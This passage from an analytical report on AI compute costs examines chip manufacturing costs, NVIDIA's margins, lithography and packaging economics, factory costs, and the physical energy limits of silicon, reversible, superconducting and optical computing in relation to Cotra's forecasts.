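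| Both | 18 | 4.5–12.6 | 1.4–4 |

Performance per dollar shows a similar pattern. At 16 bits, it rose about 2.1-fold from A100 to H100 servers and 1.8-fold from the H100 to the GB200, or 3.8-fold in total. Using the GB200's 8-bit performance instead raises the total to 7.6-fold. For the GB300, which performs best at 4 bits, the gain is about 19-fold. This is more than the table allows, partly because adding the second piece of silicon raised the chip's manufacturing cost only slightly relative to its price.

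So in about six years, chips achieved between half and nearly all of the doublings Cotra expected from these two sources in twenty years. The range is wide because it's unclear how much training can run at 4 bits without making the models worse. Counting from the V100, whose rental price she used for her price estimate, would leave even fewer doublings to come.

### Do new sources of gain always appear?

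Optimists have good reasons to expect more than the 18 that Cotra forecast. When heat stopped clock speeds from rising in the mid-2000s, designers put more cores on each chip. AI developers then moved from ordinary processors to GPUs, and NVIDIA added tensor cores and support for lower-precision arithmetic. Each change came as an older source of progress was fading. Specialization may bring another large gain, because AI chips are still fairly general. Bitcoin mining chips, which perform one fixed calculation, are orders of magnitude more efficient at it than general processors. *Transformative AI and Compute* suggests that AI chips could make a similar leap if developers settled on a single design for their models.

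The usual reply is that each of these changes could happen only once, and that precision can be halved only twice more. A chip that performs one fixed calculation would also be useless if someone found a better kind of model. Meanwhile, the ordinary, repeatable gains are getting harder to achieve. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvements in density, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" despite massive research efforts.

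The history makes it likely that something new will turn up, but it is little help in predicting how large the gain will be. The gain from known sources is easier to estimate. Suppose density rises 3.2-fold by 2038, as imec plans, and then stops. If training also moves from 16 bits to 4 with no loss, and utilisation rises from 40% to 70%, the total gain is 3.2 × 4 × 1.75, or about 22-fold. If density instead keeps growing at the same pace until 2050, which would probably require the atom-thin channels, the total gain is about 68-fold.

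The higher figure, spread over the 25 years from 2025, means the cost of compute halves every 4.1 years, which matches the superforecasters' median. Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years would require a further 15-fold improvement. Her three factors for cheaper chips multiply to 8, so even if all three came true, another factor of about two would have to come from something on neither her list nor the roadmaps, such as computing without silicon.

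## How could manufacturing make chips cheaper?

Most of the price of an AI chip is the seller's margin, so stronger competition could lower the price far more than a better factory could. Lowering margins and keeping hardware in use for longer might make compute two to four times cheaper without any improvement in the chips. That is far short of the 14-fold gain still needed to meet Cotra's forecast after the best plausible progress in chips.

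### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA spends about $6,400 to make a B200 and sells it for $30,000 to $40,000. The table breaks down a price of $35,000. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the B200 has two large ones that do the calculations. The last column assumes that NVIDIA passes the whole saving on to buyers.

| Part of the price | Dollars | Fall in price if this part cost half as much |
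|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 900 | 1.3% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2,900 | 4% |
| Packaging | 1,100 | 1.6% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| Circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | 500 | 0.7% |
| NVIDIA's margin, including design costs | 28,600 | 41% |

The loss from failed packages is the least certain manufacturing cost and could be anywhere from $420 to $1,700. Epoch AI assumes that 65% to 95% of packages work.

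Estimates for older chips vary more. Tom's Hardware reports that an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James put the cost of making an H100 at about $3,100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components uses $3,480 for the H200, which has more memory than the H100. Both figures are well below the $5,300 that Cottier and colleagues estimated for the H100. By any of these estimates, buyers pay roughly five to ten times what the chip costs to make.

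Some of the margin pays for design. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA's chief executive said the company had spent more than $10 billion on its modern GPU designs. Dividing $10 billion by 5 million chips, the top of Epoch AI's assumed range for Blackwell shipments, gives $2,000 per chip, more than twice the cost of the logic dies. If the price of a B200 covered only manufacturing and design, it would be about $8,400, roughly a quarter of the current price.

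No company would stay in business long at that price, because it leaves nothing for software, support or profit. The table also somewhat overstates NVIDIA's margin. NVIDIA sells most of its chips inside servers, which probably carry lower margins, and its overall gross margin has been about 73%. Still, no factory improvement could save nearly as much as a lower margin. Google and Amazon already avoid most of NVIDIA's margin by designing their own chips. This saving can be made only once, however, so a fourfold cut in chip prices would be worth only two halvings.

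### Working out the cost of a die

The die in an H100 has an area of 814 mm². A standard formula gives the number of dies on a round wafer by dividing the wafer's area by the die's area and subtracting the dies that would hang over the edge:

**dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)**

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and A is the die's area. This gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies.

Some of them will have defects. If defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the chance that a die has none is:

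**yield = e^(−A × D)**

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an 8.14 cm² die has 0.81 defects on average, so the yield is e^(−0.81), or 44%. That leaves about 28 good dies per wafer. *TSMC to raise advanced-process prices by up to 10 percent* (Van Gerven, 2025) gives the price of a 5 nm wafer as about $18,000, which is within Epoch AI's range of $16,000 to $19,000. At that price, each good die costs about $640.

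The real figure is probably lower. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any, and NVIDIA sells H100s with some cores switched off, so a die with one faulty core can still be used. If H100 dies had the 60% yield that Epoch AI considers most likely for the B200's dies, each would cost about $470.

Cheaper wafers would make little difference to the price of a chip. Halving the wafer price would save $320 on a chip that sells for $26,000 to $30,000, which is just over 1%. Halving the number of defects would raise the yield to 67% and save about $210 per chip.

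### Why memory has become the largest cost

Memory made up 52% of what the main designers of AI chips spent on components in early 2024, and 63% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The share for logic dies stayed at 13–14%. Each generation of chips also carries more memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, the B200 has 192, and the B300 has 288. At about $15 per gigabyte, the memory in a B300 costs over $4,000.

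Cotra expected the opposite. In passages quoted by Hadshar, she estimated that moving data accounts for 70–80% of the cost of a GPU. She thought designers could make the whole chip about three times cheaper by keeping data closer to the arithmetic circuits, as part of the sixfold gain she expected from designing chips for deep learning. Moving data includes more than memory, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but designers have so far bought more memory rather than found ways to need less. A shortage in 2026 then pushed memory prices up sharply.

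### What finer lithography could save

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on the numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect:

**smallest feature ≈ k × wavelength ÷ NA**

The factor k depends on the process and is about a third in good conditions. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33, so they can print features as small as about 13 nm. The newest "High-NA" machines have an NA of 0.55 and can print features as small as about 8 nm. Intel claims this allows up to 2.9 times more density, though no planned process node comes close to that gain in one step.

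Standard machines can also reach 8 nm if they print a layer in two or more passes, each with its own mask. High-NA saves money only if one pass costs less than the standard passes it replaces. TweakTown's *TSMC could skip High-NA EUV for its next-gen A14 process* reports that IBM researchers put the cost of a High-NA exposure at up to 2.5 times that of a standard one. At 2.5 times, a High-NA exposure costs more than two standard exposures but less than three. High-NA looks somewhat better once the etching and cleaning between passes are included.

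This explains why chipmakers have made different choices. A High-NA machine costs $380 million and a standard one $235 million, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *ASML Expects First High-NA EUV Memory, Logic Products Within Months* (2026) reports that TSMC considers the machines too expensive for now, while ASML expects them to lower the cost of printing patterns over time. Futurum Group's *Will Intel Foundry’s High-NA EUV Lead Compound Into a 14A Advantage?* (2026) adds that TSMC can afford to run extra passes on standard machines because it owns many whose cost it has already written off.

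Intel moved first, and in July 2026 began shipping laptop processors with some layers printed by High-NA machines. Intel and ASML say these layers have about the same yield as layers made with several standard passes (Cutress, 2026, *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*). Samsung plans to use the machines for memory by 2028, and TSMC plans to use them for advanced chips from 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *INTC Stock Jumps Premarket As Intel Takes Early Lead*). Intel will use them mainly for its 14A process. Killian (2025), in *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool*, expected 14A production in the first half of 2027, but Futurum Group now expects high-volume production in 2029. Intel says a 14A wafer will cost more than one made with its current process, but hopes that fewer masks and simpler steps will eventually offset the extra cost.

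High-NA machines are also awkward for AI chips because they print only half the area in one exposure. A standard machine can print about 858 mm² at a time, just enough for an H100 die. With a High-NA machine, the fab would have to print the die in two halves and join them precisely. ASML, TSMC and others are developing masks twice as wide, which would solve this problem, and hope to have them ready for production by 2033.

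The cost of the machine is small when divided among all the wafers it prints. Killian gives the speed of Intel's High-NA machine as 175 wafers an hour. If it ran without stopping for five years, it would make 7.7 million exposures, and each one's share of the machine's price would be about $50. If each wafer needed 20 exposures, the machines would add $1,000 to its cost, or about $35 to each good H100 die. Real machines stop for maintenance and cost money to run, but even several times that amount would hardly affect the price of a $30,000 chip.

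### Rival ways to print a chip

Canon sells a machine that stamps a chip's pattern into a soft coating, which removes the need for EUV light and its expensive mirrors. Canon's chief executive said in 2023 that the machine's price would have one digit fewer than an EUV machine's. Stamping has long had trouble with defects and with lining up successive layers, and no major AI chip is known to depend on it.

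Substrate, an American startup, wants to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator and cut the cost of an advanced wafer to around $10,000. It would have to build its own factories and develop a whole manufacturing process, which is much harder than building a printing machine. If it succeeded, an H100 die would cost about $360 instead of $640, saving about 1% of the chip's price. Cheaper lithography could matter more if it gave TSMC a real competitor, because the wafer price includes TSMC's profit.

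### Smaller dies, better packaging and automated factories

Dividing a large die into smaller ones raises the yield, because a defect then ruins less silicon. If a designer split the H100's die into four dies of about 204 mm² each, about 300 of them would fit on a wafer and 82% would work, which is enough for 61 processors. The silicon for each processor would cost about $295 instead of $640. If the links between the dies added 10% to the area, the cost would be about $330.

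Failed packages could easily cancel the $310 saving. They already add about $1,000 to the cost of the B200, which joins only two dies. NVIDIA used two dies to make a bigger processor, not to save money. Each is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, so joining them was the only way to do it.

Better packaging yields would save more than cheaper silicon. The dies and memory in a B200 cost $3,800, which comes to $4,750 per working package if 80% of packages work and $4,000 if 95% do. The $750 saving is nearly as much as the logic dies cost. It also seems quite likely, because Epoch AI puts the yield of TSMC's older and simpler form of CoWoS packaging at 95–99%, and yields of the newer form improved through 2025.

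Packaging has been a large part of a chip's cost before. According to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), Gordon Moore noted that packaging cost more than the silicon in early integrated circuits. Manufacturers could therefore put more components on each chip at almost no extra cost, until yields fell too far.

Packaging chips on large rectangular panels instead of round wafers could also cut costs. Only four 100 by 100 mm packages fit on a 300 mm wafer, and they cover 57% of it. A 510 by 515 mm panel holds 25, which cover 95% of it. If panels cost the same to process per unit of area, packaging at this size would be about 40% cheaper. The saving on a B200 would be at most $440, because its package is smaller and wastes less of the wafer, but the saving will grow as packages get larger. Packaging firms already use panels for simpler chips. However,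 large panels tend to bend as they heat up, and the tiny connections in an AI chip tolerate very little bending.

Automation would probably save less. Robots already carry wafers around advanced fabs, and wages are a small part of a wafer's cost. Better software could still find the causes of defects sooner or keep expensive machines running for more hours. The benefit would mainly be higher yields, and perfect yield would save only about $360 on an H100 die.

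### Factories keep getting more expensive

A factory for the most advanced chips costs $20 billion to $30 billion, according to SemiWiki. Under Rock's law, an old rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, this cost doubles every four years. *Running Faster*, a chapter of an online history of chipmaking, describes a 1975 joke in Intel's boardroom that Rock's law would eventually end Moore's law. If Rock's law held until 2050, a single factory would cost well over a trillion dollars.

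For decades the rising cost of factories didn't matter much, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. On imec's roadmap, density now doubles only every seven or eight years. If factory costs doubled every four years and each factory made the same number of wafers, the factory cost per transistor would rise by about 8% a year. That is probably too pessimistic, since part of the past increase in cost paid for bigger factories that made more wafers.

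Using each factory for longer could also make chips cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that a $25 billion factory makes 50,000 wafers a month. Over five years it makes 3 million wafers, so the building and its machines cost about $8,300 per wafer. Over ten years, they cost about $4,200 per wafer. If new processes arrived more slowly, so that factories stayed in use for ten years instead of five, the price of an $18,000 wafer could fall by around $4,000, provided the factory's owner passed on the saving.

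Location affects the cost too. TrendForce reports that TSMC has invested more than $65 billion in its factories in Arizona, and that building and running them is one of the main reasons for its price rises.

### Has the cost of a transistor stopped falling?

Some analysts think the cost of a transistor stopped falling with the 28 nm process, which entered production in 2011. Asterisk similarly claims that density at the best available price stopped growing more than a decade ago. Other analysts think the cost has kept falling until now. PhoneArena, for example, wrote that 2 nm would be the first major new node to raise the cost per transistor if wafer prices rose 50%.

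A comparison of two large NVIDIA chips suggests that the first view is closer to the truth. The GK110, made at 28 nm in 2012, had about 7.1 billion transistors on 561 mm². The H100 has 80 billion on 814 mm², about 7.8 times the density. A 28 nm wafer cost roughly $3,000 by 2020, about a sixth of the price of the H100's wafer. The silicon for each transistor therefore became only about 23% cheaper in ten years. By Flamm's figures, the cost per transistor had earlier fallen by that much in about one year.

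But wafers get cheaper as a process matures, and early 28 nm wafers cost more than $3,000, so comparing launch prices would show a larger fall. The result also depends on yields, which fabs keep secret, and on whether the analyst uses the fab's costs or its prices. A fab can make transistors more cheaply and still charge more for them, as TSMC could do now.

The step from 3 nm to 2 nm shows how much chip costs depend on the price of a wafer. TrendForce relays two conflicting reports about that price, and PhoneArena gives another version. The last column of the table assumes that the 2 nm process fits 15–25% more transistors into the same area.

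| Source | 3 nm wafer | 2 nm wafer | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, citing EE Times | $20,000 | $30,000 | 20% to 30% higher |
| TrendForce, citing supply chain sources | $25,000–27,000 | $30,000 | 11% lower to 4% higher |
| PhoneArena | $20,000 | $22,000–24,000 | 12% lower to 4% higher |

All of these prices are rumours, but even the lower ones imply that the cost per transistor is about flat. It could rise with the next process, A16. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* reports a rumoured price of $45,000 per A16 wafer. A16 is only 7–10% denser than the 2 nm process, so each transistor would cost 36–40% more at that price. Buyers might still pay, because A16 also saves power.

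At today's margins, a more expensive wafer matters little for AI chips. If the H100's wafer cost $45,000 instead of $18,000, each good die would cost about $960 more, or 3% of a $30,000 price. If competition brought the price down to $7,500, the same increase would be 13% of the price.

### Cotra's three factors for cheaper chips

The three factors of 2 for cheaper chips in Cotra's 144-fold total, as *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises them, are:

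- Chipmakers spread their research costs over longer product cycles.
- Buyers spread the price of a chip over more years of use, because it goes out of date more slowly.
- Larger scale, greater specialisation and more intense optimisation reduce the cost of the hardware relative to the power it uses.

Longer product cycles and longer use of each chip both depend on chips improving more slowly, which is why Heim expects hardware to "first get better and then get cheaper".

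**Research costs.** Cutting design costs can't halve the price, because they are too small a part of it. If NVIDIA sold the same design for twice as long, and so sold twice as many chips, the design cost per B200 would fall from $2,000 to $1,000, saving 3% of the price. TSMC, ASML and the memory makers also do research, but the $6,400 already includes what they charge for it.

A halt could still lower the price indirectly. NVIDIA can charge so much partly because it launches each new chip before rivals have caught up with the last one. If its designs stopped improving, rivals could match them and compete on price. This could cut the price of a chip by more than half, but the saving would come from NVIDIA's profit rather than its research budget.

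**Longer use.** The saving from using chips for longer is the most certain of the three, though it is probably less than a factor of 2. In the H100 example, the chip, server and network cost $60,500 and the electricity about $610 a year. Without interest, using the hardware for ten years instead of five nearly halves the yearly cost. The saving is smaller with interest, because the owner's money is tied up for longer. At a rate of 10%, the yearly cost falls from about $16,600 to $10,500, a factor of 1.6. The chips would also have to survive ten years of heavy use without too many failures or repairs.

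Economies of scale could plausibly halve the cost of a chip, but perhaps not soon. If each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 23%, as it did for solar panels, halving it would take a bit under three doublings. AI chips already account for most of the demand for packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so they could drive that many doublings there within a few years. But according to Epoch AI, the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic wafers in 2025. Even if they used ten times as many, and everyone else's demand stayed the same, TSMC's yearly output of these wafers would not quite double.

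Higher volume has not lowered prices so far. Spending on AI chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and in 2026 TSMC and the memory makers raised their prices. Demand grew faster than supply, which can keep prices high for years even if production costs fall.

The three factors also interfere with each other. If buyers keep their chips twice as long, they need half as many new ones each year. A design that sells for twice as many years at half the yearly volume sells the same total number, so the research cost per chip doesn't fall. Factories would also have fewer orders to cover their fixed costs. Multiplying the factors therefore makes sense only if demand for compute keeps growing quickly after chips stop improving.

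### When a halt in progress would not lower prices

Ordinary processors are one test of whether chips get better first and cheaper later. Their improvement slowed after 2005. Intel had little competition for about the next decade, and prices didn't fall enough to keep performance per dollar rising quickly. Computer memory, which three companies dominate, also stopped getting cheaper for several years after 2011. In both cases, either slower progress produced no savings or the sellers kept them.

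The market for making AI chips is at least as concentrated. Tom's Hardware writes that TSMC's 3 nm to 5 nm processes face no competition from Intel and only a little from Samsung. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reports that TSMC is raising prices by roughly 5% to 10% on its 7 nm and more advanced processes. TSMC has made 7 nm chips since 2018 and must have recovered much of the cost of those factories, so a paid-off factory evidently doesn't guarantee cheaper wafers. TSMC told Culpium that its pricing is strategic rather than opportunistic.

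A halt would also do little to lower prices at first if it came just after a wave of construction, because owners would still have to recover the tens of billions of dollars they had spent on each new factory. If they had built too many, prices might fall anyway, since the owner of a finished $25 billion factory loses less by selling wafers at a loss than by leaving it idle. But nobody would then build a replacement, and prices could rise again once the surplus was gone.

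Even under strong competition, prices would eventually stop falling. Once margins are thin and the factories are paid off, the remaining costs are mostly materials, energy, maintenance and staff, which slower chip progress does not reduce.

### How far prices could fall altogether

The H100 example gives a rough estimate of the total gain. If competition cuts the chip's price from $30,000 to $7,500 and the hardware stays in use for ten years instead of five, compute becomes 2.4 times cheaper, including electricity and interest at 10%. The server and network are then the largest cost. If their price halves, which is possible because NVIDIA also earns a margin on them, the total gain is 3.8-fold. Halving the chip's manufacturing cost would take another $2,000 off its price, but this raises the gain only to about 4.2-fold, well short of Cotra's 8.

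The gain from longer use is also hard to combine with rapid progress in chips, because buyers replace old hardware when much better hardware is available. If density stops rising in 2038 and better chips deliver about a 22-fold gain, the 3.8-fold gain brings the total to about 84-fold. If density keeps rising until 2050, better chips deliver a 68-fold gain, but buyers keep replacing their hardware every five years. Lower prices then multiply that gain by 2.5, for a total of 170-fold.

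These totals correspond to halving times of 3.9 and 3.4 years from 2025 to 2050, compared with 2.5 years for Cotra. Both also depend on the assumption that the electricity needed for each operation falls as quickly as hardware costs, although the IRDS projects that energy efficiency will improve much more slowly than density.

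## How cheap can compute get before electricity sets the price?

Even if chips were free, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would probably never power much more than 10²² FLOP on ordinary silicon. This limit is 10,000 times what an H100's owner gets for a dollar now, and above every central forecast for 2050. Reaching it would take chips about 200 times more energy-efficient than the H100. If efficiency improves much less than that, electricity will slow the fall in cost well before compute reaches 10²² FLOP per dollar.

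### What free chips would still cost to run

The limit on FLOP per dollar follows from a chip's energy efficiency and the price of energy:

**FLOP per dollar ≤ FLOP per joule ÷ dollars per joule**

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 36 million joules. An H100 performs 989.4 trillion FLOP per second at 700 watts, which is 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. A dollar of electricity therefore pays for about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, with the chip still drawing full power, a dollar pays for 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

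This is only 20 times the 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar that the owner gets with hardware included. Any larger fall in cost requires more efficient chips as well as cheaper ones. If the energy to switch a transistor keeps falling by 11% per node, as the IRDS projects to 2034, and chips also use lower precision and higher utilisation, the electricity per operation would fall about 20-fold by 2050 instead of the 68-fold assumed above. The total gain would be about 140-fold instead of 170-fold, and electricity would make up a quarter of the cost.

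### Where the energy goes

Moving numbers takes much more energy than doing arithmetic on them. In figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), sending one bit across a chip takes 600, and fetching one bit from DRAM takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as doing one operation on it.

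Transistors and wires use energy because they hold electric charge. To turn a 0 into a 1, the chip charges a wire and the transistor gates connected to it. To turn it back, the chip drains the charge and the stored energy becomes heat. Smaller transistors hold less charge, but the charge held by each millimetre of wire has barely changed, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Wires used about half of this energy in 2004, and they probably use most of it now.

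Transistors also leak current when they are off. The H100's 80 billion transistors would waste about 520 watts with the leakage typical of older, flat transistors, but only about a hundredth of a watt at the lowest leakage measured in fin-shaped ones.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

**minimum heat = k × T × ln 2**

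Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit replaces two possible states with one, which makes the device more ordered. The second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear elsewhere, and it appears as heat. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

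Ordinary logic erases information constantly. An AND gate has two inputs and one output, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

One 16-bit operation on an H100 uses about 250 million times Landauer's minimum energy, partly because each operation involves thousands of transistors. Each switch also needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum to keep random thermal motion from flipping bits too often. Most of the rest comes from wires and from the voltage, which is about 0.7 volts in current chips.

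Lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy because energy use depends on the square of the voltage. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but it would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and a chip with billions of such transistors would make too many errors. Below about 0.2 volts, circuits become so slow that they leak more energy during each operation than the lower voltage saves. Another analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

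### How efficient could silicon become?

Ho and colleagues estimate the limit by adding the energy for transistors to the energy for wires:

**energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)**

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire holds at a given voltage. The estimate is for a 4-bit operation, and each quantity has a range.

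| Quantity | Range at the limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | one for each switch |
| Capacitance per metre | 20 to 200 picofarads | about 200 today |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | about 240 nm today |
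| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | about 0.7 today |

The lower figure of 30 transistors applies if only a tenth of the multiplier switches at a time. The upper figure applies if everything switches and the control circuits need ten times as many transistors as the multiplier. That overhead is realistic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, and a simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors are used for these operations, the overhead is about tenfold.

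At the middle of every range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times, and the typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. At 36 million joules of electricity per dollar, this gives about 10²² FLOP per dollar.

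The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the limit probably lies between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the limit has about a one in four chance of being below 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per dollar, Cotra's revised forecast for 2050.

The 207-fold figure looks optimistic for any chip made before 2050. The capacitance of wires hasn't fallen since 2007, and the IRDS projects no change through 2037. It also projects that by then gates will be 38 nm apart, compared with 48 nm now, and the voltage will be 0.6 V. All three values are at the pessimistic end of Ho and colleagues' ranges. With these values and a mid-range 300 wires per operation, efficiency improves only about 11-fold.

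The model also includes only the wires within the arithmetic circuit. At the estimated limit, a 16-bit operation uses 3.4 femtojoules. If a chip used each number from DRAM in 1,000 operations, fetching it with today's DRAM would add 80 femtojoules to each operation. The chip could not get near the limit unless memory also became far more efficient.

### When would the trends reach the limit?

If the cost of compute halved every 2.5 years, a dollar would buy 10²² FLOP in about 2053 from Cotra's 2022 starting point, or in about 2061 from her 2020 starting point. At the superforecasters' median rate, it would take until about 2081. If chip prices per operation kept halving every 1.7 years, as they did from 2023 to 2025, the cost of the chip alone would fall to a dollar per 10²² FLOP by about 2044.

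Energy efficiency would have to keep pace. GPUs have doubled their 32-bit operations per joule about every 2.7 years. At that rate, the 207-fold gain over the H100 would take until about 2043, and at the IRDS's rate it would take much longer.

Total cost would stop following these trends before compute reached the limit of 10²² FLOP per dollar, because the hardware would have to be free to reach it. At 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per dollar, electricity would already be 40% of the cost, even if chips were as efficient as Ho and colleagues think possible.

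Hardware progress may also slow as it nears its limits. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, multiplies the rate of progress by the share of the distance to the limit that remains, measured in factors of ten. If Cotra's revised trend followed this rule towards a limit of 10²² FLOP per dollar, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 2050, a tenth of her forecast. The rule is an assumption, but if it holds, a limit that trends would reach only in the 2050s could make compute much more expensive in 2050 than those trends predict.

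### Cheaper electricity, lower precision and slower chips

Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar is about 100 times higher than this limit. Reaching it with 16-bit arithmetic would require electricity at a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or a different kind of hardware. *GATE* also reaches about 10²⁴, but it assumes 4-bit arithmetic and electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour.

| Efficiency | Price per kilowatt-hour | Maximum FLOP per dollar |
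|---|---|---|
| H100, 16 bits | 10 cents | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Roadmap values for wires and voltage, 16 bits | 10 cents | 5.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate, 16 bits | 10 cents | 10²² |
| The same | 1 cent | 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate, 4 bits | 10 cents | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| The same | 1 cent | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

One cent per kilowatt-hour is within the range of Baumgärtner and Farmer's forecasts for solar electricity in 2050, which run from 0.8 to 1.5 cents. Those are costs of generation, and a data centre that runs all night would also have to pay for storage or another source of power. If it ran only in sunshine, for perhaps six hours a day, it would need four times as many chips to do the same work, which makes sense only once chips are very cheap.

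The 16-fold gain from 4-bit arithmetic is probably too high. It applies to the multiplier, but moving a number with a quarter as many bits still takes a quarter as much energy. The H100 only doubles its speed when going from 16 to 8 bits at the same rated power. A fourfold gain is more likely where moving data uses most of the energy, and even that requires models to be able to learn at 4 bits.

Running chips slowly at a low voltage also saves energy. Going from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut the energy for charging wires about 12-fold, and Markov reports that such slow circuits may use 100 times less energy. Ho and colleagues' voltage range already includes most of this gain, so it can't be counted on top of the 207-fold gain. The owner would also need more chips to make up for the lost speed.

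### Reversible chips

A reversible chip avoids Landauer's limit by never erasing information. It keeps enough of each calculation to run it backwards, and it returns most of the energy to the power supply instead of losing it as heat. To do this, it has to raise and lower voltages gradually, a technique called adiabatic switching. Halving the speed roughly halves the energy lost per operation, according to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing such chips.

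Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that reversible computing might suit AI because many slow chips working in parallel can do the same work as a few fast ones with less energy. But the electricity saved has to pay for the extra chips. Running an H100 at half speed in this way would save about $1,500 of electricity over five years, while the second H100 needed to keep up would cost $60,500 with its server and network. If hardware instead cost a hundredth as much as electricity, running ten times as many chips at a tenth of the speed would cut the total cost about fivefold. So reversible computing saves money mainly once electricity has become the limit.

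Engineers have been trying to build adiabatic chips for decades. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made test chips, many of which worked as expected, but that none became a commercial product.

The most advanced is probably Ice River, a chip from the London startup Vaire Computing. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Earlier that year, Vaire had said that tests of its components pointed to a 50% energy saving, but nobody had independently verified this when Kahn (2025) reported it. At the GPU trend of energy efficiency doubling every 2.7 years, ordinary chips achieve a 30% saving in about a year and a half. Ice River's logic was also very simple, mostly adders and circuits that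 shift bits along a line, because Vaire had put more of its effort into the power supply, its co-founder told eeNews Europe.

The power supply is the hard part because it must take back and return nearly all of a chip's energy in every clock cycle, perhaps a billion times a second. The usual component for this is an inductor, which stores energy in a current, but ordinary inductors lose too much of that energy. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors that store more energy in less space. By his calculation, one layer of them could supply a small chip that controls a quantum computer and uses at most 0.165 watts. A chip like the B200 would need hundreds of layers.

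Reversible circuits also need extra wires to carry information they can't throw away, and extra steps to undo intermediate results. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, called reversible computing "the only future for general digital computing" in the subtitle of a 2021 talk, *Reversible Computing*. The evidence so far doesn't support counting on reversible computing before 2050, though Frank may be right about the physics in the long run.

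### Superconducting and optical computing

Superconductors carry current without resistance, so charging and moving signals can waste very little energy, but most superconductors work only when extremely cold. At 4.2 kelvin, about −269°C, Landauer's limit is 71 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, which cancels the advantage, and real refrigerators need considerably more. Superconducting chips can therefore use less energy than silicon chips only because silicon chips use far more than Landauer's limit.

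In September 2026 physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published an estimate that a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting film could store a bit and switch it using about five times Landauer's minimum energy. Even if refrigeration used 1,000 times as much energy as the bit, the total would be hundreds of times less than switching a gate uses today. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* reports that the fivefold figure comes partly from simulations, and that one of the three peer reviewers opposed publication because the team had inferred the energy instead of measuring it. The estimate also covers only a single memory bit driven at 150 kilohertz, about 12,000 times slower than an H100's clock. Markov describes earlier superconducting circuits that went below Landauer's minimum by working reversibly, but they apparently couldn't be scaled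 up.

Optical computing would avoid charging long wires by using light to carry signals. Light can also multiply grids of numbers as it passes through a suitable arrangement of components. The best-established use is communication. In 2013, Intel showed a 100-gigabit-per-second optical link that could replace copper cables between chips.

Calculating with light is harder. Most designs are analogue: the brightness or phase of the light represents a number, so noise limits precision and errors build up over a long calculation. Memory is still electronic, and converting each number to light and back takes energy. An optical processor therefore has to use each number in many operations before it saves any energy, and it doesn't reduce the energy needed to fetch that number from memory.

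## How much compute can be built, and why did rents rise in 2026?

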